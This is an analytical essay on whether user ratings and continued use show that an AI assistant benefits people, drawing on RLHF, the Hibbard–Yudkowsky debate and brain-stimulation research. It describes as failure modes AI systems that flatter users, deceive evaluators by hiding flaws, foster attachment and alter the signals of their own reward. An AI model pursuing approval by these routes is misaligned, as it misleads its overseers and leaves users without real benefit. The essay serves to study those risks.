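# Human feedback as evidence of benefit when an AI system can induce satisfaction

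## How human approval is used to train and judge AI

In AI development, human feedback means the ratings, comparisons and other expressions of satisfaction that people give in response to what a system does. Developers use this feedback to train systems and to judge the finished product. In both cases, they assume that people are satisfied because the system has benefited them, that is, improved their lives. The assumption fails if a system can satisfy people in some other way.

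Suppose a company runs a conversational assistant and asks its users every month how content they are with their lives. Over a year, the average answer rises steadily. The company also has records, shared with the users' consent, of their health, sleep, debts, friendships and progress on the tasks they bring to the assistant, and none of these has changed. The rise in contentment does not show whether the assistant has done its users any good, because the company would see the same rise in each of three cases. The assistant may have helped them in some way that nobody measured. Contentment may be good in itself, even if nothing else improves. Or training may have produced an assistant that makes people feel content regardless of what happens in the rest of their lives.

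### From a rating to a trained system

After its initial training, a language model can continue text plausibly but does not reliably give useful answers. Developers then train it further to do so, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people score highly. Scott Emmons, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, said in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that ChatGPT and Llama both relied on RLHF and that Anthropic used variants of it.

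The process usually starts with paid raters. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, following written guidelines. Because training needs far more scores than people can supply, developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what a rater would prefer. It gives each response a number, r, and a standard formula turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

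P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a rater would choose it is about 73 percent, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 percent. Developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices the raters made. They then use it to score responses written by the assistant, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They commonly subtract a penalty for drifting far from the original model, since the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. This procedure increases the reward model's prediction of what a rater would prefer, and no step in it measures benefit.

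Approval also comes from the people the assistant is meant to serve, who can rate its responses with a thumbs-up button. Developers can train on these ratings or use them to choose between candidate models. They also compare versions by randomly assigning live users to each one and measuring which group gives more favorable ratings, stays longer or returns more often the following week. Random assignment provides good evidence that the version caused the difference, but it doesn't show how it did so.

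Evaluators, the people whose judgments developers use to train or assess a system, include both paid raters and users. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's medical question will not live with the consequences of either and has no time to grow fond of the assistant. A user may spend months with the assistant and so have far better evidence of whether its advice worked, but the assistant also has far more opportunity to influence that user's judgment.

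Not all training depends on human approval. In programming and mathematics, developers can often reward code that passes its tests or a proof that a checker accepts. Advice and companionship have no such check, and developers rely much more on approval there.

### Benefit, feeling, report, choice and score

The phrase "satisfied users" conflates five things that can vary separately. If a man asks the assistant about a dispute with his landlord, the benefit is any resulting improvement in his life, such as the return of his deposit. The felt state is his relief when the conversation ends. His report is what he expresses, such as a thumbs-up, a survey rating or a smile. His choice to continue is his decision to come back the next day or renew his subscription. The score is the number that the company computes from many such reports and choices, or that a reward model computes as a substitute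 for them.

A user may feel relieved for weeks by bad legal advice, until he loses his deposit. He may press the thumbs-up out of politeness, or return every night to an assistant he rates poorly because nobody else is awake. A reward model may give a high score to a kind of response that no rater has read. The user may well mark down an accurate warning that his claim will fail, even though it could save him a court fee.

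Reports and choices are satisfaction signals, which an observer can read as signs that a person is satisfied. A company can record them within seconds at almost no cost, but it cannot directly observe the feeling of satisfaction. Benefit matters most but is the hardest for developers to measure, because it may take years to appear and theories of welfare disagree about what it consists in.

### Routes to a higher score

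Training on a score strengthens whatever behavior raises it, and several different kinds of behavior can raise it. Induced satisfaction is satisfaction that the system produces by means other than benefiting the person.

| Route | How it raises the score | Does it pass through benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | The user's problem gets smaller | Yes |
| Informing | The user learns what the system did, or how things stand | Only if the user gains from knowing |
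| Flattering | The user enjoys praise or agreement | No |
| Creating attachment | The user grows fond of the system and would miss it | Sometimes; the score rises either way |
| Altering mood | The user feels better about everything, including the system | Only if the better mood is itself a benefit or leads to one |
| Acting on the brain | A drug or a current produces the feeling directly | As for mood |

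The familiar case is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness.

A system can inform its evaluators accurately and still serve them badly. Emmons and four coauthors studied evaluators who see only part of what a system does, and he explained their results to Filan with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. The child may sweep the dirt under the couch, which makes the house look better than it is. They call this deceptive inflation. Or he may carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents notice him working. This gives them a more accurate picture of his effort, but the cleaning takes longer and disturbs his parents, who wanted to watch television. This is overjustification, which means correcting an underestimate at the expense of the task.

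The paper proves that if a system maximizes the evaluator's estimate, either its behavior is already the best possible by the evaluator's real preferences, or it does at least one of these things relative to that best behavior. The paper's definition of deception requires neither intention nor a model of the evaluator's mind. A system can come to deceive through trial and error, because training keeps whatever behavior earned more approval.

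Both of those failures concern what the evaluator believes about the system's work. But a user who knows exactly what the assistant did may still rate it more highly because they are attached to it or were in a good mood when asked.

Attachment is also hard to classify, since company can benefit a lonely person. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Muehlhauser (2015), in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that people will want the kind of close relationship with AI systems that allows intrusion and manipulation. He thought prohibiting such relationships was unrealistic, but hoped that an informed public would demand limits on the goals for which companies exploit them. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a corporation called Omniscience that gives everyone a constant electronic companion and instructs the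 central server connecting the companions to maximize profits. The customers would presumably rate their companions highly. Omniscience could learn from those ratings how attached its customers were, but very little about whether the companions had made them better off.

Surgeons already act directly on the brain, with consent and for good medical reasons. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes in a region chosen for the patient's disease and implants a pulse generator, typically below the collarbone, that sends current to them. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025), US regulators approved the treatment for essential tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. Obsessive–compulsive disorder is so far the only psychiatric condition with approval, under a humanitarian exemption. Stimulation is designed not to destroy tissue, and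 clinicians can adjust or reverse it. It also affects mood. Depression and anxiety generally ease, apathy sometimes increases, and stimulation toward the front and underside of one common target, the subthalamic nucleus, can cause hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood that clinicians can usually manage by changing the settings. Sremic and colleagues also note that mood frequently improves alongside the original disease. Improved mood alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a patient feels better because the disease has eased or because the current acted directly on mood. Researchers are now developing devices that adjust their own output to the patient's brain activity, and for psychiatric use they are looking for signals that track changes in mood.

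### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Concern about training machines on signs of happiness predates RLHF. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that fixed laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that designers should instead give machines emotions, above all love for every human. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as a source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Machines might also learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values. Hibbard saw one danger: a machine that simply maximized average happiness might learn behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people.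 Like RLHF, the scheme first learns a predictor of human reactions and then trains against it, but Hibbard's predictor detects expressions of happiness, while a reward model predicts ratings.

In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked the idea on a mailing list. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his objection that the goal "gets satisfied by euphoride", apparently a euphoria drug, and equally by quintillions of microscopic mannequins. The drug would make people feel happy without benefiting them, while the mannequins would display happiness that nobody felt. Yudkowsky also warned in that message that a system of Hibbard's kind would appear to work for as long as it lacked the power to do anything else. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a machine that is trained to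 make humans smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. It also describes a machine that is rewarded when people press a button to show they are pleased. That machine ends up storing ever larger numbers to represent its total reward, which then no longer depends even on people reporting that they are pleased.

Hibbard first answered that intelligence means predicting the long-term effects of behavior. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family life, friends, shelter, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction, and would act on that model. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice is a simple reward to him, but never tempts him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recorder.

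The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used the 2001 proposal as its example of a technical failure and asked whether the galaxy might end up tiled with molecular smiley faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than a person does. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it required a machine that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't distinguish a smiley from a human face. He also complained that Yudkowsky had ignored a revised design from 2004, in which people's agreement continually updates the machine's recognition of happiness, and the happiness it recognizes rewards its actions.

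Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the outcome looks stupid only by the standard of what the programmers wanted. He argued that a machine does not get to review its own code and reject code that does the wrong thing. Nobody would have marked the smiley faces as errors while the machine was weak, because it could not yet make them. Once it was strong, a few frowning humans would count for little against so many smiles. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 design. Hibbard was surely right that such a powerful machine could tell smiley faces from human smiles, but it does not follow that its reward would depend on the difference, and Hibbard's replies that week did not show that it would.

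A lesser-known exchange from the same days is closer to the case of the assistant with contented users. Hibbard had asked his critics to assume a machine that reads human emotions as accurately as any human and models what makes each person happy in the long run. Robin Lee Powell, another list member, objected that such a machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. The machine in this objection reads emotions correctly, and the people do feel pleasure. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that most of us would not recognize long-term life satisfaction in someone in that state. He argued that we look for activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the machine would judge the same way.

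That answer changes the test from how a person feels to how other people would judge his life. This is harder to cheat, as long as those other people stay unchanged. But Hibbard also wanted the machine to keep relearning the signs of happiness from humans as they evolved, and if it had altered all of them, it would be learning from signs it had shaped itself.

In his later book, Hibbard conceded that the 2001 proposal was open to this kind of corruption and might lead AI systems to alter humans so that they express more happiness. A drawing in the book shows a machine earning its reward by helping someone, then performing brain surgery on that person so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps. Hibbard proposed judging each possible future by the values people hold now, before the machine can change them.

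## When a high rating is evidence of benefit

A high rating is evidence of benefit only so far as people who have benefited are likelier to give one than people who have not. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a high rating given benefit divided by its probability given no benefit. At a ratio of 1, the rating shows nothing. For any other value, Bayes' rule gives the effect:

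odds of benefit after the rating = odds of benefit before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and half of them have benefited from it, treating benefit as a simple yes or no. If 90 percent of the users who benefited rate it highly, and 20 percent of the others do, the company receives 450 high ratings from users who benefited and 100 from users who did not. The probability that a user who gives a high rating has benefited is therefore 450/550, or about 82 percent. Now suppose the company releases a more flattering version, and 85 percent of the users who have not benefited rate it highly. The total number of high ratings rises to 875, of which 450 still come from users who benefited, so the probability falls to about 51 percent. Because 50 percent of all users benefited, a high rating is now almost no evidence of benefit, even though the users who benefited rate the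 assistant as they did before.

| High ratings among users who benefited | High ratings among users who did not | Likelihood ratio of a high rating | Probability of benefit after a high rating | Probability of benefit after a low rating | Share of all ratings that are low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% | 45% |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% | 17% | 3% |

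The probability that a satisfied user has benefited also depends on how many users benefit overall. If nine in ten do, a satisfied user has very probably benefited, but a high rating with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 only raises that probability from 90 percent to about 90.5 percent. The company would be right to think that its satisfied users were better off, but almost all of its evidence would come from the overall rate of benefit rather than from the ratings.

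### Why complaints can stay informative

In the last row of the table, a high rating is almost no evidence of benefit, but a low rating is still informative. Only 1 percent of the users who benefited give a low rating, compared with 5 percent of those who did not. Of 1,000 users, 30 give a low rating, and 25 of those 30 have not benefited.

This can happen whenever flattery works on most people but not on all of them. Suppose it leads nine users in ten to give high ratings, whether or not they have benefited, and the remaining tenth rate as they did before the flattery began. High ratings then come from 99 percent of the users who benefited and 92 percent of those who did not, so a high rating raises the probability of benefit only from 50 to 52 percent. Low ratings come from 1 percent and 8 percent, the same one-to-eight ratio as in the first row of the table. Complaints are therefore ten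 times rarer than before the flattery, but a complaint still lowers the probability of benefit to 11 percent.

However, low ratings are weaker evidence when genuine complaints are so rare that accidental low ratings can outnumber them. If flattery won over 99 users in 100, 0.1 percent of the users who benefited and 0.8 percent of the others would genuinely complain. If another 2 percent of each group gave a low rating by mistake, most low ratings would be accidents, and a low rating would lower the probability of benefit only to about 43 percent.

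Useful advice can also cause complaints, as the accurate warning in the landlord dispute did. Suppose 60 percent of users who receive useful but unwelcome advice rate it highly, compared with 90 percent of users who receive pleasant but useless advice. If the two kinds of advice are equally common, a high rating lowers the probability that the advice was useful from 50 to 40 percent, and a low rating raises it to 80 percent. In that case, a company that treated every complaint as a failure would train its assistant to stop giving useful advice.

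### Errors that users share

Averaging many ratings mostly cancels errors that differ from person to person, such as those caused by a bad mood or a misread scale, but it does not remove errors that everyone makes in the same direction. Suppose individual ratings on a ten-point scale typically miss the right value by 2 points in one direction or the other. The average of 100 ratings will then typically miss by 0.2 points, and the average of 10,000 by 0.02. But if the assistant's charm adds half a point to everybody's rating, both averages will be about half a point too high, and the company with 10,000 ratings will be much more confident in its inflated average.

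Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a case from a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked to them like a grasp. If an approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, as in the first row of the table, and three evaluators approve and make mistakes independently, the ratios multiply to about 91 and the probability of a real grasp rises from 50 to about 99 percent. But if the same camera angle fools all three whenever it fools one, the second and third approvals add nothing and the probability stays at 82 percent, the level after the first approval. In that case, a second camera would help more than any number of extra evaluators.

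People who evaluate chatbots also share some habits. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were more satisfied with denser answers and found answers with several references more credible. Their form asked about many separate qualities, but they reduced these to a few general impressions of completeness, clarity and natural style. Practice made them more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. A chatbot that learned to write dense answers with plenty of references could therefore raise its scores with most such evaluators, and a longer questionnaire would not reveal the problem.

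Comparing the ratings of two versions of an assistant removes an error only if the error is the same size for both. If users rate everything half a point too high out of politeness, the difference between the versions will still be correct. But if one version is more flattering, the difference in ratings will include the effect of the extra flattery.

### Subtracting a known bias

An assistant can raise a rating by helping the user or by pleasing them without helping, for instance with charm. The company sees only the combined effect on the rating.

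In the first example, 55 percent of all ratings were high. Suppose the figure is 76 percent a year later. The assistant may now benefit 80 percent of its users, up from 50 percent. Or it may still benefit 50 percent, while the share of unhelped users who rate it highly has risen from 20 percent to 62 percent. Both explanations fit the new figure exactly, so collecting ratings from more users would not distinguish between them.

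The company can separate them if it knows from some other source how people rate the assistant when it has not helped them. Call the overall share of high ratings h, the share among users who benefited t, and the share among users who did not f. Then:

share of users who benefited = (h − f) / (t − f)

If h is 76 percent, t is 90 percent and f is 20 percent, then 80 percent of users benefited. If f is 62 percent instead, 50 percent did. The company can thus subtract a known bias from the total, even if the bias is large and everyone shares it, but it still will not know which users benefited.

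As f approaches t, small errors in f change the result more. Suppose t is 90 percent, f is 85 and h is 87. The formula then implies that 40 percent benefited. If f is actually 86, the correct figure is 25 percent, and if it is 87, nobody benefited. When f equals t, no correction is possible. The company also has to estimate f, for example by giving some users an equally charming assistant that cannot help them, much as a sham-controlled trial does in medicine. It has to measure f again after further training, which may have made the assistant more charming.

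Lang and Forré propose a more detailed correction for cases where evaluators have misunderstood what a system did. Developers would model what each evaluator believed the system did and treat the feedback as a judgment of that behavior. If an evaluator approves of the robot hand because she thinks it has grasped the ball, her approval is good evidence that she values grasping. Ordinary training would instead count her approval in favor of hovering in front of the ball, which is what the hand actually did, even though she has given no evidence that she values that.

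Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of numbers, each measuring how strongly the evaluator believes that a particular feature of the behavior is present. To get her score for a video, each number is multiplied by the value she places on that feature, and the results are added. Suppose she gives 5 points to a video she believes shows a grasp and a smooth movement, and 4 points to a video she believes shows a grasp and a jerky movement. If smoothness counts as the absence of jerkiness, a grasp must be worth 5 points to her and jerkiness must be worth −1. If the hand in the first video never touched the ball, developers can use these values to score that video at 0, although she gave it 5.

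This works only if her beliefs about what the videos show vary enough from one video to the next. If she thought that every video showed both a grasp and a jerky movement, we could not learn from any number of scores how much she valued each. Lang and Forré prove when this ambiguity disappears. Roughly, any two sets of values that would have led her to give the same feedback must also assign the same worth to everything the system might actually do.

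In another of their examples, the evaluator misses a security vulnerability in code. If she has marked down other programs for vulnerabilities she noticed, developers can estimate how much she minds them and apply that penalty to the one she missed. If she has never noticed any, her feedback doesn't show how much she would mind.

The proposal is theoretical and was presented without experiments. It requires an accurate model of what evaluators believe and assumes that their values are fixed. It is therefore better suited to ratings distorted by misunderstanding than to ratings distorted by attachment or altered mood. If a lonely user remembers exactly what the assistant told him but rates it highly because he is fond of it, developers have no false belief to correct. They would need to know how much his fondness adds to the rating.

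### Laughter during brain surgery

A signal can carry information about benefit even when it has been induced. Deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness of intrusive thoughts and repetitive rituals, is a hard test of this claim. Surgeons often place the electrodes in or near the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward and motivation. Stimulation there can make patients smile or laugh within moments.

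*What's in a "smile?"* (Okun, Bowers and colleagues, 2004) describes one such patient. When the surgical team stimulated one side of her brain, she smiled with the opposite half of her face and became euphoric. The researchers confirmed the smile by measuring changes in the video image of her lower face. The smile and the euphoria stopped when the current did. Nothing good had happened to her, so this was a clear case of induced satisfaction by the definition used for AI systems.

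Yet this kind of reaction may predict who gets better. *Smile and laughter induction and intraoperative predictors of response* (Haq, Foote and colleagues, 2011) followed six OCD patients for two years. During surgery, the team tested a scripted series of stimulation settings and recorded each patient's mood and behavior. Five of the six smiled at least once, and at higher voltages some of the smiles grew into natural laughter. As voltage increased, mood rose at sites where current produced smiles and tended to fall at other sites. Two years later, the patients who had laughed at a larger share of settings had larger drops on the Yale-Brown scale, the standard measure of OCD severity (p = 0.034).

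Haq and colleagues saw fewer smiles and laughs when they repeated the tests one and two months after surgery, and none after that, so the later improvement was not simply the same reaction continuing. *Long-term habituation of the smile response with deep brain stimulation* (Springer, Bowers and colleagues, 2006) had reported the same loss in a single patient, whose smiles did not come back even after long periods without stimulation.

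In *Acute stimulation effect of the ventral capsule/ventral striatum*, Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with four patients at least two weeks after surgery. They tried each electrode contact at several voltages, and neither the patient nor the psychiatrist who judged the reactions knew the settings.

| Patient | Settings that produced a smile or laugh | Drop in OCD score after 15 months | Drop in depression score after 15 months |
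|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 7.7% | 15.6% |

The four patients ranked in the same order for laughter and for improvement, except that the middle two were swapped. Tsai and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80, which was not statistically significant. Four patients can be ranked by improvement in 24 orders, and four of those match the laughter ranking at least this well. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result one time in six, and a perfect match one time in 24.

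Results from six patients do not prove much more. If Haq and colleagues used an ordinary linear correlation, their p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 (almost no relationship) to 0.98. They also examined other correlations between patients' reactions and later outcomes, and none was significant. A team that tests six independent correlations, none of them real, has about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one this strong.

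The wider literature adds little. *A Systematic Review of Treatment Outcome Predictors in Deep Brain Stimulation* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 17 studies that looked for predictors of how OCD patients would respond, and only the one by Haq and colleagues concerned laughter. In that study, smiles did not predict improvement at all, and laughter did not predict it in the short term.

The outcome measure is also a problem, because clinicians score the Yale-Brown scale by interviewing patients about their symptoms, and a patient whose mood responds strongly to current might describe the same symptoms as less troublesome. The depression scores are a small check on this. Tsai and colleagues' first patient improved by almost a third on the OCD scale, but their depression hardly improved, so a general lift in mood is unlikely to explain that patient's result.

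#### How a common cause could explain the link

Even if patients who laugh are more likely to improve, the laughter need not have helped anyone. A well-placed electrode might produce laughter on the day of the test and, separately, relieve the illness over the following months. Suppose surgeons place the electrode well in 50 of 100 patients. Of these 50, 35 laugh and 40 improve. Of the other 50, 10 laugh and 15 improve. Suppose also that within each group, patients who laugh are no more likely to improve than those who do not. Across all 100 patients, though, 69 percent of those who laugh improve, against 44 percent of those who do not, because those who laugh are more likely to have a well-placed electrode.

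Some anatomical evidence supports this explanation. The sites where Haq and colleagues produced laughter were relatively deep, close to the midline and toward the back of the target area. According to *The Use of Tractography-Based Targeting in Deep Brain Stimulation for Psychiatric Indications*, surgeons have moved the target farther back over the years because they saw better results there. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2024) mapped the best sites in 58 patients and found one within the bundle of fibers above the ventral striatum and another farther back. Among 22 patients at two other centers, differences in outcome were partly explained by how closely the stimulation matched this map. *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD* (Dufault, Potvin and Patry, 2026) compared a wider range of targets and found that effectiveness varied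 more than twofold between them.

The fit is imperfect. The 2024 map showed less than the best results in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and Tsai and colleagues produced euphoria most reliably from the deepest contacts, which lay close to it. They also warn that higher voltages may spread current into neighboring tissue involved in recovery from OCD. In that case, how far the current spreads would matter as well as where the electrode sits.

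The common cause might instead lie in the patient. *Psychiatric News* reported that the researchers behind the six-patient study suspected a link between OCD and the ability to laugh, because others had found that people with OCD had difficulty laughing and that treatment helped them laugh again. *A Neuroanatomy of Positive Affect Display* raises the possibility that people with a history of depression tend to suppress positive feelings, which could affect how they react to stimulation. Patients who laugh easily might simply have a more treatable illness. Researchers could separate this from the effect of position by comparing contacts within the same patient. If position matters, treatment through the contacts that produced laughter should work better than treatment through the others. A study that reports only one laughter figure and one outcome for each patient doesn't allow that comparison.

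#### Using laughter to choose a setting

Because OCD symptoms usually take weeks or months to improve, clinicians often take mirth or a spontaneous smile as a sign that the current has reached the right circuit (Vissani, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2026, *Pallidal alpha activity is an electrophysiological biomarker of symptom severity*). Vissani and colleagues looked for a more objective guide in the brain's electrical activity. They found a rhythm that was stronger in patients with more severe OCD and at the contacts that clinicians had chosen for treatment. The link to the chosen contacts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clinicians had chosen them partly by the patients' immediate reactions.

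A patient who never laughs while doctors test stimulation settings may still get better. In *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, Beydler, Katzell and colleagues (2023) tried many combinations of contacts and settings on one woman without producing a smile or euphoria. Months later she estimated that her OCD had eased by 25 percent and that she spent four to five fewer hours a day on compulsions, but the clinic did not repeat the Yale-Brown scale at that visit. A lift in mood also does not guarantee lasting relief, even from depression. *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation* recounts that good moods in OCD patients encouraged doctors to try the same target for depression. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes a randomized trial of 30 patients that found no significant difference from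 sham stimulation.

A clinician can use laughter to predict improvement only while it depends on whatever makes the treatment work. In the example of 100 patients, 55 improve. If the surgeon turned up the voltage until all 100 laughed, and the extra current did nothing else, the same 55 would improve and laughter would no longer help to pick them out. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* (Provenza, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) calls early mirth a possible predictor of recovery but notes counterexamples. In practice, extra current can also do harm. Two of the study's first five patients became disinhibited enough to cause problems in the days after the team switched on the stimulator, and clinicians had to reduce the current.

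A user's fondness for an assistant could be evidence of benefit in the same limited way. People who bring more of their problems to the assistant may get more help and also grow fonder of it, so fondness would predict benefit without contributing to it. If developers then train the assistant to make people fond of it whether or not it solves their problems, fondness will no longer reliably predict benefit.

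## Liking, wanting and continued use

A company may reasonably trust what its users do more than what they say. A polite thumbs-up takes almost no effort, but coming back every evening takes time and renewing a subscription takes money, so a user who has done both for a year seems to have given better evidence that the assistant is worth having. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from what they buy.

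That reasoning is sound if people continue with things because they find them pleasant or useful. But researchers have known for more than sixty years that electric current in certain parts of the brain can make an animal or a person press a button for hours, and later work suggests that the current can do this without giving much pleasure. If conversation with an assistant can have even a mild version of this effect, users might keep using the assistant whether or not it benefits them.

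### Rats that worked for electric current

In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University were trying to repeat Yale experiments in which current in a rat's brain made the rat avoid whatever it had just been doing. Their electrodes did not always end up where they intended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. In one test, the experimenter pressed a hand-held button to give a rat in an open field quarter-second bursts of current. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst, as a 2024 National Academy of Sciences memoir recounts. An X-ray suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the middle of the brain.

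Olds and Milner then let rats control the current, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes. For three hours, each press of a lever sent current into the rat's brain, and for another half hour a press did nothing. The researchers counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. While the lever worked, rats with electrodes in some places pressed much more, rats with electrodes in others pressed less, and in many places the current made no difference. Since the box and the lever were the same throughout, the current must have caused the extra pressing.

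*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives rats' pedal-pressing rates from later experiments. Without current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour because the pedal stood in front of the box's only opening. After that, it did so about five times an hour or less. With current at a rewarding site, rats pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the most effective sites, they reached 7,000 presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then continued at the same rate.

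Olds also measured how much discomfort rats would accept for brain stimulation. A rat could earn three bursts of current at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to earn three more at another. Olds raised the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats running for stimulation endured far more painful shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without any. The usual argument for trusting choices over words would imply that the stimulation was worth more to these rats than a meal was to hungry ones, yet it met none of their bodily needs. When people put up with a lot to keep using something, they are not using it casually or out of politeness, but their persistence does not explain why they keep using it.

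To test whether the rats pressed only from a compulsion that took hold in a small box, Olds moved the pedal to the end of a maze. On the first day, the rats' first run took more than 100 seconds on average. By the fourth day, their first run took about 12 seconds, even though they had not yet received any current that day. They had evidently learned where to find the current and went looking for it.

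How long a rat kept pressing a pedal to stimulate its brain depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for as long as they physically could. A rat with an electrode farther forward pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. An experimenter who ran only short sessions would not have seen that this rat could lose interest.

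### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in the 1950s in institutionalized patients with conditions such as schizophrenia, depression and epilepsy. Some who had been in deep despair smiled, talked and even giggled when he switched on the current, but their symptoms returned when it stopped. So he gave a handful of patients buttons that let them stimulate themselves.

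The most famous of them was a 24-year-old man known as B-19, who had epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly with suicidal depression. In one three-hour session he pressed his button about 1,500 times, and he protested when the researchers took it away.

Heath's treatment of B-19 was abusive. B-19 was gay, which is not an illness, and Heath tried to make him heterosexual. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, report using his reactions to the current to start heterosexual arousal and behavior. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, this included sex with a prostitute. Mind Hacks describes B-19 as consenting, but a suicidal psychiatric patient could not easily refuse doctors who also controlled his access to a current he badly wanted. The abuse also makes the data less reliable,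 because the people who recorded what B-19 felt were trying to show that their method had worked.

### A patient who asked for limits

A case from the treatment of chronic pain is more useful for judging continued use. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a brain region that relays sensation. Soon after the operation, she found that the current also produced erotic sensations. She heightened them by running the stimulator at 75 percent of its maximum, with short bursts at full strength.

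At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase its current. She continued despite several episodes of disturbed heart rhythm. Over the last two years Portenoy and colleagues describe, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water excessively at times and did almost nothing else. Tests during stimulation showed weakness and loss of feeling on her left side, worse verbal ability and higher levels of stress hormones.

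At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. A record of the device's use would have shown her choosing it over everything else in her life. But her requests for limits were also choices, and they suggested that she wanted to use it less. Anyone who infers her preferences from her behavior has to explain why one of these choices should count and the other should not.

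The woman's history may have made her unusually vulnerable. A blog post, *woman addicted to brain implant* (2009), quotes a record of heavy addiction to opium-based painkillers and alcohol, and its writer blames her tendency to addiction rather than the implant. Even if the writer is right, her continued use of the stimulator was not evidence that it was improving her life.

### Wanting without liking

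Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and Morten Kringelbach, a neuroscientist at Oxford, explain such cases by distinguishing liking from wanting, which usually go together. Their 2008 paper, *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, defines liking as the pleasure a reward gives and wanting as the motivation to get it, and treats learning about rewards as a further process. Both liking and wanting can be conscious, but each also has a basic form that need not be. The basic form of wanting makes an object or action attractive and hard to ignore, even if the person doesn't expect to enjoy it.

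To test this, researchers used facial reactions to taste as a measure of liking, because these reactions do not depend on how hard an animal works for something. Newborn babies lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats and mice react in similar ways. Researchers can put sugar into a rat's mouth, film its face and count how often its tongue comes out.

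Several experiments changed wanting without changing liking. Mice with a mutation that raises levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, ran faster toward sweet rewards than normal mice but licked their lips no more often, and if anything less. Amphetamine, which also raises dopamine, made rats work harder for sugar without increasing their liking reactions. Rats without dopamine would starve unless people fed them, yet they still licked their lips when sugar reached their mouths.

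Current from electrodes like the ones Olds and Milner used made rats eat more, but while eating they shook their heads and wiped their mouths, as rats do when something tastes bad. In *Scientific American*, Berridge and Kringelbach take this as evidence that the rats wanted food that gave them no pleasure.

Researchers can also increase a rat's liking reactions to sugar by putting a morphine-like substance in a spot of about one cubic millimeter in the nucleus accumbens. The same substance makes the rat want more food across a much larger part of that region. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) write in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that pleasure depends on a few small hotspots like this one, while a large, widely distributed system generates wanting.

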